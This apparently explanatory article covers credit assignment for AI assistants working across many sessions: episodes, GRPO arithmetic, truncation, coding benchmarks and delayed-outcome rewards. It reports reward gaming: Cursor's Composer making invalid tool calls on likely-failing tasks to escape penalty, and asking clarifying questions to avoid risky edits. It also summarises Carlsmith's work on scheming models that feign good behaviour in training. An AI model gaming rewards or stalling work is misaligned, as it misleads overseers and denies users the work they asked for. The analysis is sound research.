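# Credit assignment for assistant work spanning many sessions

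## Sessions, episodes and credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. It has taken a new form now that people use AI assistants built on large language models for coding, research and writing that take several days. Developers often train these assistants on one task or conversation at a time, but the result that matters to the user may depend on several.

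Suppose a researcher builds a data-analysis tool with an assistant over three days. On Monday they decide what the tool should do, and the assistant writes the code that loads and cleans the data. On Tuesday it adds the statistical analysis. On Wednesday it adds the charts, and the researcher runs the tool on the full data set for the first time. Each day is one session, a continuous stretch of work after which the assistant keeps only what it or the researcher saved. In this example, the saved material is the code and a handoff note, a text the assistant writes in one session to help a later one. The three sessions together make up the project.

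If the tool works, the success becomes visible on Wednesday, but Wednesday's work may have been easy only because Monday's code came with tests and Monday's note recorded how missing answers are marked in the data. If the tool produces nonsense, the fault may lie in Wednesday's charts, in Monday's cleaning code, or in the assistant's decision on Tuesday to overwrite a correct note. On Monday the assistant could have hurried to a result that looked good by evening, or spent part of the day on tests and a note that would help later. Whether training favours the slower option depends on which later results it counts.

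### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action in a given state, or situation. An assistant's policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An action may be a single token, a whole reply or a command to a tool. In *Agentic RL*, an overview of training methods, Wolfe points out that the state for a model with tools includes both the text in front of the model and the condition of outside things such as files and databases. When Tuesday begins, Monday's handoff note is one of those outside things.

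Training alternates between rollouts and policy updates. In a rollout, the model makes attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. In a policy update, an algorithm adjusts the model to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

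G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1. The value of a state is the average return that the current policy earns from it. The advantage of an action is the average return after that action, minus the value of the state. If the policy averages 6 from some state and one action leads to an average of 8, that action's advantage is 2. Updates use the advantage because a high return may only mean that the starting state was good.

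The optimization horizon is how far ahead an action's consequences still count in training. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up rewards and credits them to the actions within it. Discounting shortens the horizon by gradually reducing the weight of later rewards, while the end of an episode cuts it off completely. If Monday's session is a complete episode, Monday's actions get no credit for Wednesday's success, even without discounting (γ = 1).

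### How GRPO compares attempts

To compute an advantage, an algorithm needs some estimate of what the policy would normally have achieved. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for language models, trains a second network for the purpose, called a critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares attempts with one another:

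1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an attempt receives the resulting number as its advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, within limits that keep the model from moving too far at once.

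The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a GRPO advantage as depending entirely on how an answer did relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If one attempt in four succeeds (reward 1) and three fail (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of the successful attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of the failed attempts gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model can learn nothing from the group's rewards.

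In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) train a model to maintain a memory over many conversations. They argue that comparing an attempt with its peers becomes unfair once the attempts have saved different things. One attempt may do well on Tuesday only because it inherited a better note from Monday. A developer can make the comparison fair by starting every Tuesday attempt from the same saved files. But then a good note raises every score in the group, and subtracting the average removes the increase, so Monday's note gets no credit from the comparison, however much it helped.

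GRPO is also coarse, since it gives decisive and trivial choices in the same attempt the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* tried a finer variant with a reward at the end of each reasoning step. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from the end of its own step onwards, so a step gets no credit for good steps before it.

### Four boundaries

Four different limits apply to the researcher's three days, and they are easy to confuse.

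| Boundary | What sets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The amount of text the model can process at once | May fill several times on Monday alone |
| Session | User and assistant stop work; only saved material remains | One day |
| Episode | The developer's training set-up | Part of a day, one day or all three |
| Project | The user's purpose | All three days |

An episode can continue after the context window fills. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on tasks that overflow the window. When the text reaches a fixed length, the system prompts the model for a summary, and the model continues from that summary and a record of the plan. One training attempt can chain several such stretches, and the reward at the end of the task applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries.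 If a summary omits something important and the task fails, both the summary and the work that followed it become less probable. On Cursor's own benchmark, trained summaries introduced half as much compression error as a carefully tuned summarization prompt and used a fifth of the tokens.

In a test, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary has a section on what remains broken and what the next assistant should do, much like a handoff note between two sessions. In Composer's training, the final reward also goes to the summaries, but a handoff note written on Monday gets a share of Wednesday's reward only if the developer has put both days into one episode.

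Compression complicates GRPO. Wolfe quotes the developers of the language model GLM-5.2, who say they moved to PPO on long tasks because attempts at the same prompt break into different numbers of pieces with very different lengths, making them awkward to compare within a group. PPO's critic can judge each attempt by itself.

The word "session" is used in two senses. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about a service for long-running work, a session is a durable log of everything that has happened. The log sits outside the context window, and the software around the model can crash, restart and resume from the last entry. Anthropic's post on long coding projects is closer to the everyday sense, with structured files carrying context from one session to the next. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani likewise says that a new session starts blank, and compares it to a shift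 of engineers who remember nothing of the previous shift. The researcher's three days are sessions in this second sense.

### When a session is not really the episode

Training may still depend on what happens beyond a session, even if a developer scores each session separately and calls it an episode. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, distinguishes two relevant concepts.

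The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. A consequence falls within that span only if a later update responds to it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the span cannot exceed six months, because no update could respond to anything later, and it may be far shorter. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that the developer has chosen to call an episode and rewards at its end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's interaction with one user.

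Carlsmith uses a small game to show that the period designers call an episode can differ from the period over which training shapes behaviour. Each day an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. If training optimises only for reward within the day, it should favour taking the 1, since any gift from yesterday arrives regardless of what the agent does today. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in a game of this type in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, ordinary policy-gradient methods (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) learned to take. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes learned to give, even though it was designed to ignore later days. In the plot he reproduces, two of five agents gave almost 90% of the time. He thinks that an agent in the habit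 of giving starts more of its days with a gift, so its estimate for "give" includes gifts that resulted from earlier giving.

Selection outside the main training loop can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the developer keeps the one that did best in the last game. This favors agents that sacrifice early games to do better in the last. A developer creates the same kind of loop by scoring each session separately but releasing whichever version of an assistant leads users to finish more projects. Carlsmith thinks such loops may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates themselves.

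Scoring each session separately therefore does not establish a session cut, meaning a training set-up in which actions get no credit for rewards that arrive after their session ends. Whether there is a cut depends on whether saved files persist from one training session to the next, how the algorithm forms its estimates, and how the developer chooses among finished models. For GRPO with identical starting files, the arithmetic above suggests that the cut is real. When the files differ between attempts, it is less clear whether there is a cut, and experiments are better evidence than what the set-up is called.

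Even a real cut limits only what training responds to. In Carlsmith's example, a model that learns to collect gold coins within ten minutes may acquire the goal of collecting them for all time, if that goal scores equally well. A supervisor can also reward Monday's work for its likely effect on Wednesday. Carlsmith does not count such predictions as lengthening the incentivized episode, because Wednesday has not yet happened, but he accepts that they can train a model to work towards distant results. One reader on the Alignment Forum, where he posted the chapter, objected that the concept is confused and that he treats something that is at most rare as impossible by definition. The objection affects his conclusions about scheming more than the warning about sessions, which requires only that the two spans can differ.

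### The levels at which current methods assign credit

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, from January 2024 to the end of July 2026. Zhang sorts the methods by the unit that receives credit:

- Tokens. VinePPO, for example, stops partway through an answer, samples several continuations and takes their average reward as the value of that point.
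- Segments and steps, such as one line of a derivation.
- Turns, each a complete reply or a tool call with its result. ArCHer trains a critic to score whole turns and then uses those scores to train the tokens inside them.
- Agents, where several models work together and a method such as M-GRPO divides credit among them.

Most of these methods try to improve on assigning credit to the whole trajectory, as GRPO does, because trajectories can be very long. A school mathematics problem takes one turn and a few hundred tokens, while repairing real software can take over 100 turns and 500,000 tokens. In a trajectory that long, dozens of correct actions share the penalty for a wrong command at turn 3. Zhang first suggests that the signal per action is roughly a hundred times weaker over 100 turns than over one, but later writes that no universal multiplier follows from length alone. The later statement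 is safer, which leaves the rate of decay uncertain.

Zhang does not include sessions among the levels of credit assignment. Zhang does list two related open problems: multi-day experiments by research agents, and credit for memory, where retrieving a fact may look useless at turn 5 and prove critical at turn 25. *Memory-R2*, by Yan and colleagues, does assign credit by session, although Zhang files it under "memory operation". It computes a separate reward for each session, from questions whose answers depend on that session, and trains on up to 32 sessions in a single rollout. The sessions are fixed, pre-existing dialogues, so nothing the model saves can change what the user does next. This makes the problem a good deal easier than the researcher's.

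Zhang also defines an action's credit as the average difference in reward between taking that action and taking a stated alternative, when both runs start from the same restored state and the same policy finishes them. Monday's session therefore has no single contribution until the alternative and the policy are specified. Logs of past work are a poor substitute for these reruns. Zhang constructs a case in which text, actions and outcomes together are not enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed. A developer could restore the files from Monday's session and rerun the assistant, but restoring the researcher's state is harder because the researcher remembers the first run.

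## What a reward cut at session end fails to teach

The researcher's three days yield rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃. With no discounting, the project return is R₁ + R₂ + R₃, and a developer who cares about finished tools would train the assistant to raise the average of that sum. Cutting the reward at session end instead credits each day's actions with only that day's reward. The two training updates differ in a few terms.

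### The terms that disappear

A policy-gradient update multiplies a direction by a reward. Write g₁ for the direction of change in the model's weights that makes Monday's actions more probable (formally, the gradient of the log-probability of those actions), and g₂ and g₃ for the same thing on Tuesday and Wednesday. The gradient of the project return is then the average, over many attempts, of

(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) × (R₁ + R₂ + R₃)

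Multiplying this out gives nine products. Three of them (g₂R₁, g₃R₁ and g₃R₂) pair an action with a reward from an earlier day. They average to zero, because nothing the assistant does on Tuesday can alter Monday's rating. Six products remain:

g₁R₁ + g₂R₂ + g₃R₃ + g₁R₂ + g₁R₃ + g₂R₃

Cutting the reward at the end of each session keeps the terms g₁R₁, g₂R₂ and g₃R₃ and drops g₁R₂, g₁R₃ and g₂R₃. Without g₁R₃, Monday's tests get no credit for making Wednesday's work easier. Tuesday's decision to overwrite a correct note also gets no blame for making Wednesday's work worse, because g₂R₃ is missing. In a ten-session project, the cut drops 45 of the 55 terms, though this count doesn't measure how large each term is.

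An assistant can still learn from g₂R₂ to look for a handoff note on Tuesday and use it well, since that raises Tuesday's rating, but it can't learn from g₂R₂ to write the note on Monday.

The assistant has two options for Monday. The quick approach produces a tidy table by evening. The documented approach includes the tests and the note, so the researcher sees a little less finished work. The numerical ratings for the two options are as follows.

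| Monday's approach | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Documented | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Let p be the probability that the assistant chooses the documented approach. The average project return is 1.8 + 0.8p, so training on the whole project raises p, but Monday's average rating is 1.0 − 0.2p, so training with the reward cut off at the end of the session lowers it. Training with the cut would still favour the quick approach even if the later gains were ten times larger.

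GRPO amplifies the small difference in Monday's ratings because it divides by their standard deviation. In a group of two quick and two documented attempts, if the Monday ratings average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each quick attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each documented attempt −1. If GRPO scores the same attempts on the whole project, the average is 2.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, and the advantages swap signs. The 0.2 that documentation loses on Monday therefore trains the assistant away from it as strongly as the 0.8 it gains over the project would train the assistant towards it.

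Ordinary discounting does much less damage. If each later session counts γ times as much as the one before, the documented approach still scores higher as long as γ + γ² exceeds 0.4, which holds for any γ above about 0.31.

Developers still have a practical reason to keep episodes short, which is that long trajectories give a weak signal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also found this pattern in a survey of 1,547 papers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a common compromise in which a verifier scores one complete session on one task. This passes credit back across many tool calls, but not beyond the task.

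### Ends and interruptions

Cutting off reward at the end of a session does no harm if the researcher asks for a single chart, gets it and never returns, because there are no later rewards to lose. On Monday evening, however, the project is only paused for the night, so the cut discards any later rewards.

*Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a widely used software interface for training environments, uses reinforcement learning's standard distinction between termination and truncation. An episode terminates when the task reaches a state from which no more reward can come, and is truncated when the task could have continued but time ran out. A driver should optimize for a set number of laps if the race ends there, but should act as though the race continues if only the recording stops.

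*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when training treats a time limit as the real end of a task. In one test, an agent on a small grid can walk to a nearby goal worth 20 or a more distant one worth 50, and each attempt stops after three steps. If the learning update treats that stop as a real end, the agent learns to head for the closer goal. If the update instead adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned after the stop, the agent learns to head for the more valuable goal, even though each attempt still stops after three steps.

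The repair changes one line of the calculation. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the learning target is

- r, if the task has truly ended;
- r + γV(s′), if it continues or if something merely interrupted it.

V(s′) is the continuation value, the reward expected from the rest of the task starting in s′. In a simulation of a hopping robot, an agent that was told its time would run out after 300 steps learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall over, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This makes sense if only distance at step 300 matters. An agent trained on stretches of only 200 steps, with the continuation value added at each interruption, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

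For the researcher's project, the assistant's Monday score becomes R₁ + V(S₁), where S₁ is the state in which Monday leaves things. With exact values, the quick approach scores 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the documented approach 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. These are the project returns, so the right choice wins again, and Monday's update no longer has to wait for Wednesday. On average g₁V(S₁) equals g₁R₂ + g₁R₃, the two terms that the cut removed from Monday. Adding V(S₂) on Tuesday restores g₂R₃ in the same way. (Potential-based shaping, a related technique, pays for changes in an estimated value.)

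The estimate can be rough and still work. The true continuation values differ by 1.0, and the documented approach scores higher as long as the estimated difference is more than 0.2, so a critic that captured only a quarter of the benefit of good documentation would still favour that approach. But if the critic gave every Monday evening the same value, say 1.3, the quick approach would still score higher and the assistant would go back to it.

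Pardo and colleagues warn that the method depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states so that the agent sees enough of them. For an assistant, this means starting many Tuesday sessions with good notes, bad notes or no notes. Even then, the continuation value depends on the assistant's policy. If the assistant never opens the notes folder on Tuesday, an accurate critic will assign no value to Monday's note, so note-writing and note-reading have to improve together.

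Current training software already supports the repair. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast routines for calculating credit on graphics processors, sets the value after a termination to zero and uses a continuation value supplied by the developer after a truncation. It also warns against using the next entry in the stored data, because that entry belongs to another episode. With assistants, it might be the start of another user's project. Estimating the continuation value is harder. PPO's critic could learn to do it, but a developer who uses GRPO must build a separate predictor. The developer must also mark which session endings were interruptions, and the researcher may not know when a session ends whether they will return.

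### What goes unlearned

In coding, tests take time to write and are useful when a later change would have broken something. Dividing the code cleanly into parts also takes time, and helps if the next feature needs that division. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real scheduling library. Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, had to make the library work under a newer version of Python. The original developer had solved this with a definition that covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, so a reward confined to the first session would have been the same for both. At the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the request.

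The example is slightly unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code that relied on the developer's definition had that definition in front of them. But it shows how long such a problem can stay hidden.

In research, the assistant may try three ways of matching participants across data files on Monday and find that two fail. Recording the failures doesn't improve Monday's result, though it could keep the assistant from repeating them on Tuesday. Checking assumptions early can even lower the reward. If the assistant checks whether each row represents one participant and finds that it doesn't, Monday's session ends with a problem instead of a table of results. Unless the rater gives credit for finding the problem, the assistant scores lower than if it had never checked.

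A similar problem arises with long reports. Agreeing on an outline takes up a session and produces little text. Using "participant" consistently instead of "respondent" matters mainly once there are several chapters. An assistant rewarded only for results within the session would score higher by writing a fluent first chapter and leaving whoever writes the fourth to fix the inconsistencies.

A reward cut at session end also gives too little credit for questions about what the user needs, because it counts the answers only as far as they improve the same day's work. Asking on Monday who will read the charts interrupts the work and may irritate the researcher, and the answer is of little use until Wednesday. The measurements so far concern code, so these examples from research and writing rest on the arithmetic alone.

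### What survives the cut

Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of human work, including software with tests and papers with careful notes, and the model will imitate those habits to some extent. Cutting off the reward at session end removes one reason to keep them. If every attempt in a group includes tests, GRPO can't compare attempts with and without them, so the habit stays. The habit weakens if some attempts score higher because they leave tests out.

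Behaviour that raises the reward within the session can also still be learned. For example, tests written in the morning may catch a mistake before the evening's rating. A developer can extend this to earlier work by making today's reward depend on whether yesterday's work still holds up. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target checks that passed. In 1,000 of the tasks, there were also tests for existing behaviour, and the reward fell to zero if the agent broke any of them. On problems that the model newly solved after training, it avoided breaking things that were supposed to stay intact. So single tasks alone can teach an assistant to protect old work, provided that somebody has already written the tests, and a quick earlier session would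 have left none.

The third thing a reward cut at session end can still teach is anything a grader can see at once. A reward for passing tests scores two working solutions equally, even if one is needlessly complicated. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes an AI grader agent that inspects the code and runs checks before ranking the solutions that passed. In the researcher's example, a grader could reverse the choice without knowing anything about Wednesday by adding more than 0.2 to Monday's rating for the tests and the note.

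It is less clear that graders would reward the right things. Pan and colleagues found that the size of an agent's earlier change, its complexity and its distance from the developers' solution did not predict trouble in the next task. The property most consistently linked to later success was whether the earlier change had touched the functions that the next task would need. A grader at the end of a session can't judge that without knowing what the next task will be.

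### Agents that build on their own code

Most coding benchmarks resemble a reward cut at session end, because each task starts from clean code that people wrote. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead make agents continue from their own work.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts each agent with an empty folder and a specification that grows over three to eight stages. Every stage is a fresh session that inherits only the folder. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java by the fifth, so an agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program will have to rewrite it. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 stages, and none of the 15 models completed any problem without a failure. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. Ignoring the tests carried over from earlier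 stages raised this to only 28.1%, so much of the difficulty lay in the individual stages.

Erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths, rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written repositories. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code helped at the start, but the code generally still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate. With that instruction, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

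*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares isolated and continuous work on the same tasks. The researchers reconstructed 98 development goals from the histories of seven software projects and scored agents on both the new features they completed and the old behaviour they preserved. Scores exceeded 80% when each task began from the correct code, but reached at most 38.03% when agents continued from their own code. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but breakages accumulated faster than the agents repaired them.

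In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models through up to 20 rounds of changes on each of 100 tasks. Each task covered 233 days of real development on average. Their score can give later rounds more weight than earlier ones, the reverse of a discount factor. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked, and only two Claude Opus models got through more than half. Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones, so these figures will probably soon be out of date.

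Scores could fall over many rounds simply because an agent that fails the first task carries the failure into the second, even if it was careful about the future. To measure the harm from cutting off reward at session end, we need cases where work looked fine at the time but caused trouble later. Two studies come close to isolating such cases.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests, then gave the same follow-on task to an agent working from its own version and to one working from the human version. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points for GLM 4.7. Standard measures of the first version's complexity did not explain the failures.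 Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were a better clue, although a second model acting as judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models each on 100 sequences of three tasks. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and 14.0 points lower if all earlier tests also had to pass. But when the agent's code passed every earlier test and did not already solve the next task, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

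Patel and colleagues find that code can pass its tests and still do harm, but Pan and colleagues find no such harm. Differences between the programs they studied may explain part of the conflict. Half of the programs in Pan and colleagues' study had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a typical change involved 17, so a poor design could do little harm. Patel and colleagues saw their largest fall on long edits across many files in professional software. They also ran each case only once, with no repeated runs from identical code to show how much results vary by chance. Pan and colleagues could check this on the first task. I would give Pan and colleagues' study more weight for small changes and treat the question as open for large ones.

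### Whether the training horizon is to blame

None of the five benchmarks can show what a model fails to learn when its training reward stops at the end of a session. They test finished models, and none compares two versions of a model that differ only in how far ahead their training rewards extended.

A reward cut at session end is also a poor explanation for inherited failures, the largest harm that Pan and colleagues measured. At the second task in a sequence, an inherited failure means that the agent did not solve the first. A reward at the end of the first session, based on the same tests, would already have penalized that failure, and weak ability is enough to explain it. The agents also could not see the tests, so they had no direct way to learn that they had broken something. Rising erosion fits a session cut better, because the current session's tests do not detect it, but an agent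 might also write tangled code because it cannot do better or because nobody told it what was coming.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the rankings of MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell when later rounds counted for more, while those of Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. They conjecture that the companies train their models differently, but they have no evidence about the training itself. Deng and colleagues point out that GPT 5.2 scored 23.30%, while its coding specialist, GPT 5.2-Codex, scored 13.46%. They suggest that optimizing for isolated tasks may not carry over to long projects. But GPT 5.3-Codex, another coding specialist, scored 28.88%. These models differ in too many ways for either comparison to establish whether training explains the results.

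A proper test would be to train the same model twice on the same projects, once with reward cut off at the end of each session and once with the return from the whole project, and compare the code each version leaves behind. *LatentGym* (2026) reports a similar comparison in artificial environments, where successive tasks share a hidden structure that the agent can discover. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on reward from the whole series raised its reward on the final task to 55% more, on average, than training on single tasks did, which the paper calls the standard approach. This is good evidence that the horizon can matter, but the agents were learning how to explore, and had no code to maintain or user to consult.

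The choice of projects would also matter. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains agents on series of tasks and credits each episode with later rewards as well as its own. It warns that this method may reduce to ordinary task-by-task training if the agent can get full marks on every task from scratch. If Wednesday's assistant could rebuild the whole tool in an hour, R₂ and R₃ would hardly depend on Monday's work, and restoring the missing terms would teach the assistant very little.

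## Outcomes that arrive after the session

To restore the missing terms g₁R₂ and g₁R₃, a developer needs R₂ and R₃, and on Monday evening neither exists. The developer can predict them, or keep a record of Monday's session and update the model once the results are in. A result that nobody can observe until the session has ended is a delayed outcome. Turning one into a training signal takes five steps:

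1. Log: the developer stores Monday's conversation, the files before and after, the version of the model that did the work, and the probability it gave to each token.
2. Wait: training holds Monday's record until a date or event fixed in advance, such as 30 days after the session or the tool's first full run.
3. Observe: a person or a program measures the result.
4. Attribute: the developer decides how much of the result to credit to Monday's actions.
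5. Update: training makes those actions more or less probable.

### What to measure

| Work | Delayed outcome | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Share of the edits still in place after a month | Bad code survives if nobody runs it; good code changes when the user's needs change |
| Code | Reverts | People often patch bad work instead of removing it |
| Code | Later bugs that trace back to the session | Bugs that nobody notices or reports |
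| Research | Someone else replicates the result | Few results get a replication attempt, and a trivial result replicates too |
| Research | The result holds on new data or under a different analysis | Useful dead ends, which leave no result to check |
| Writing | Sections kept in the final version | A discarded draft may have shown the writer what to say |
| Writing | A journal or client accepts the text | One yes or no covers every session, and reviewers disagree |

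Code is the easiest of the three to study, because version-control software records every change to every line. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a second language model to check the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

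In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to link 38,241 real conversations with the OpenHands coding agent to their outcomes. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent signals that it has finished. They then checked whether the project accepted the resulting pull request (a bundle of changes), and what fraction of the lines from each segment survived into the accepted version. Only 6% of segments could be matched to the first outcome and 4% to the second.

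The few labels were informative. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely, and its score on a standard set of 500 repair tasks rose from 46.6% to 50.4%, a modest gain of 19 tasks. Training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave a score of 46.2%. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks, where hidden tests decide success, did no better than chance at predicting which real code would survive, so test results were a poor substitute for data on what users kept.

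Code survival is still an ambiguous measure. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. By their classification, 35.6% of the later commits that changed agents' code fixed bugs, while 38.3% improved it or added features. A reward for unchanged lines would penalize both kinds of change. Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days, so a one-week check would miss most changes.

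Tracing a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug can also produce errors. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier work which found that, for 6% to 13% of fixes, the tracing algorithm's result depends on which program compares the old and new files.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor already trains Composer on how real users respond because, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. The company deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs the new version through its test suites to catch regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

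In an A/B test, the training made Composer 1.5's edits persist in the code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups from users by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. The post does not give sample sizes, margins of error, or the length of time an edit had to persist. The results show that the loop can improve a working product, but they provide little evidence of its effects on long projects.

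Most of Composer's interactions are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work for longer in the background and users return every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

The reward also failed in two ways in this loop. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task scores +1 one time in ten and −1 the other nine, for an average of −0.8. A discarded attempt has no effect on training, which amounts to a higher score of 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in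 the data as negative examples.

In the second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a fix. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

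Cursor's reward gave too much credit for asking questions, while a reward that stops at the end of the session gives too little. Neither measures how much the answer helped the project.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people judge the work, and that improving on a reward that "truly captures what users want" must by definition improve the model. The argument depends entirely on that definition. Both failures happened with real users, and the company's staff, rather than users, found the second one by watching the editing rate.

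### Why attribution gets harder with time

The longer a developer waits, the more unrelated events affect the result. Suppose each day's rating in the researcher's project varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other days. The documented approach is worth 0.8 more than the quick one over the three sessions. The developer needs about 10 projects with each approach for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the project continues for seven more sessions that Monday's choice doesn't affect, the number rises to more than 30, because the noise accumulates while the benefit stays at 0.8. Jackson and colleagues get feedback within the hour, but they still describe their training signal as noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress.

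A long program doesn't help much either, since a thousand lines from one project provide far fewer than a thousand independent results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compared code from the agent Devin with human code in 22 ways across projects. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 comparisons showed that people had to change Devin's code sooner. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

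The researcher and later sessions also contribute to the result. Several conversations may feed into one pull request, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the user may undo the agent's changes or add fixes before the project accepts it. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 accepted pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent made all the substantive changes in 218. People made some of them in 71 and all of them in 20, and it was unclear who made them in the other 16.

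If the assistant chose Monday's approach at random, the researchers' influence adds only noise. Careful researchers will be equally common in projects with and without tests, so the influence averages out over enough projects. If the researchers chose the approach, their influence can add bias, because the careful ones may have asked for tests and would have finished a working tool without them. A developer who learns from such logs will credit the tests for success that came from the researchers' care. GRPO's group comparison can't remove this bias, because each researcher goes through Monday only once.

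Abandoned projects cause a third problem. The quick approach in the example earns 1.0 on Monday and an average of 0.4 on each of the later days. Suppose those later averages come from two kinds of project. In half of the projects, the researcher continues and gives a reward of 0.8 on both later days. In the other half, the researcher gives up after Monday, so both later rewards are zero. The average return is still 1.8. But a developer who drops unfinished projects sees only the half that earned 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which is the same as the documented approach earns, so the advantage of documentation disappears from the data.

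Leaving out abandoned projects causes the same problem as the broken tool call, on a larger scale, because work that goes badly enough drops out of the data and is never penalized. Scoring the missing days of every abandoned project as zero can instead penalize good work, for example when the researcher stopped because Monday's table had already answered the question.

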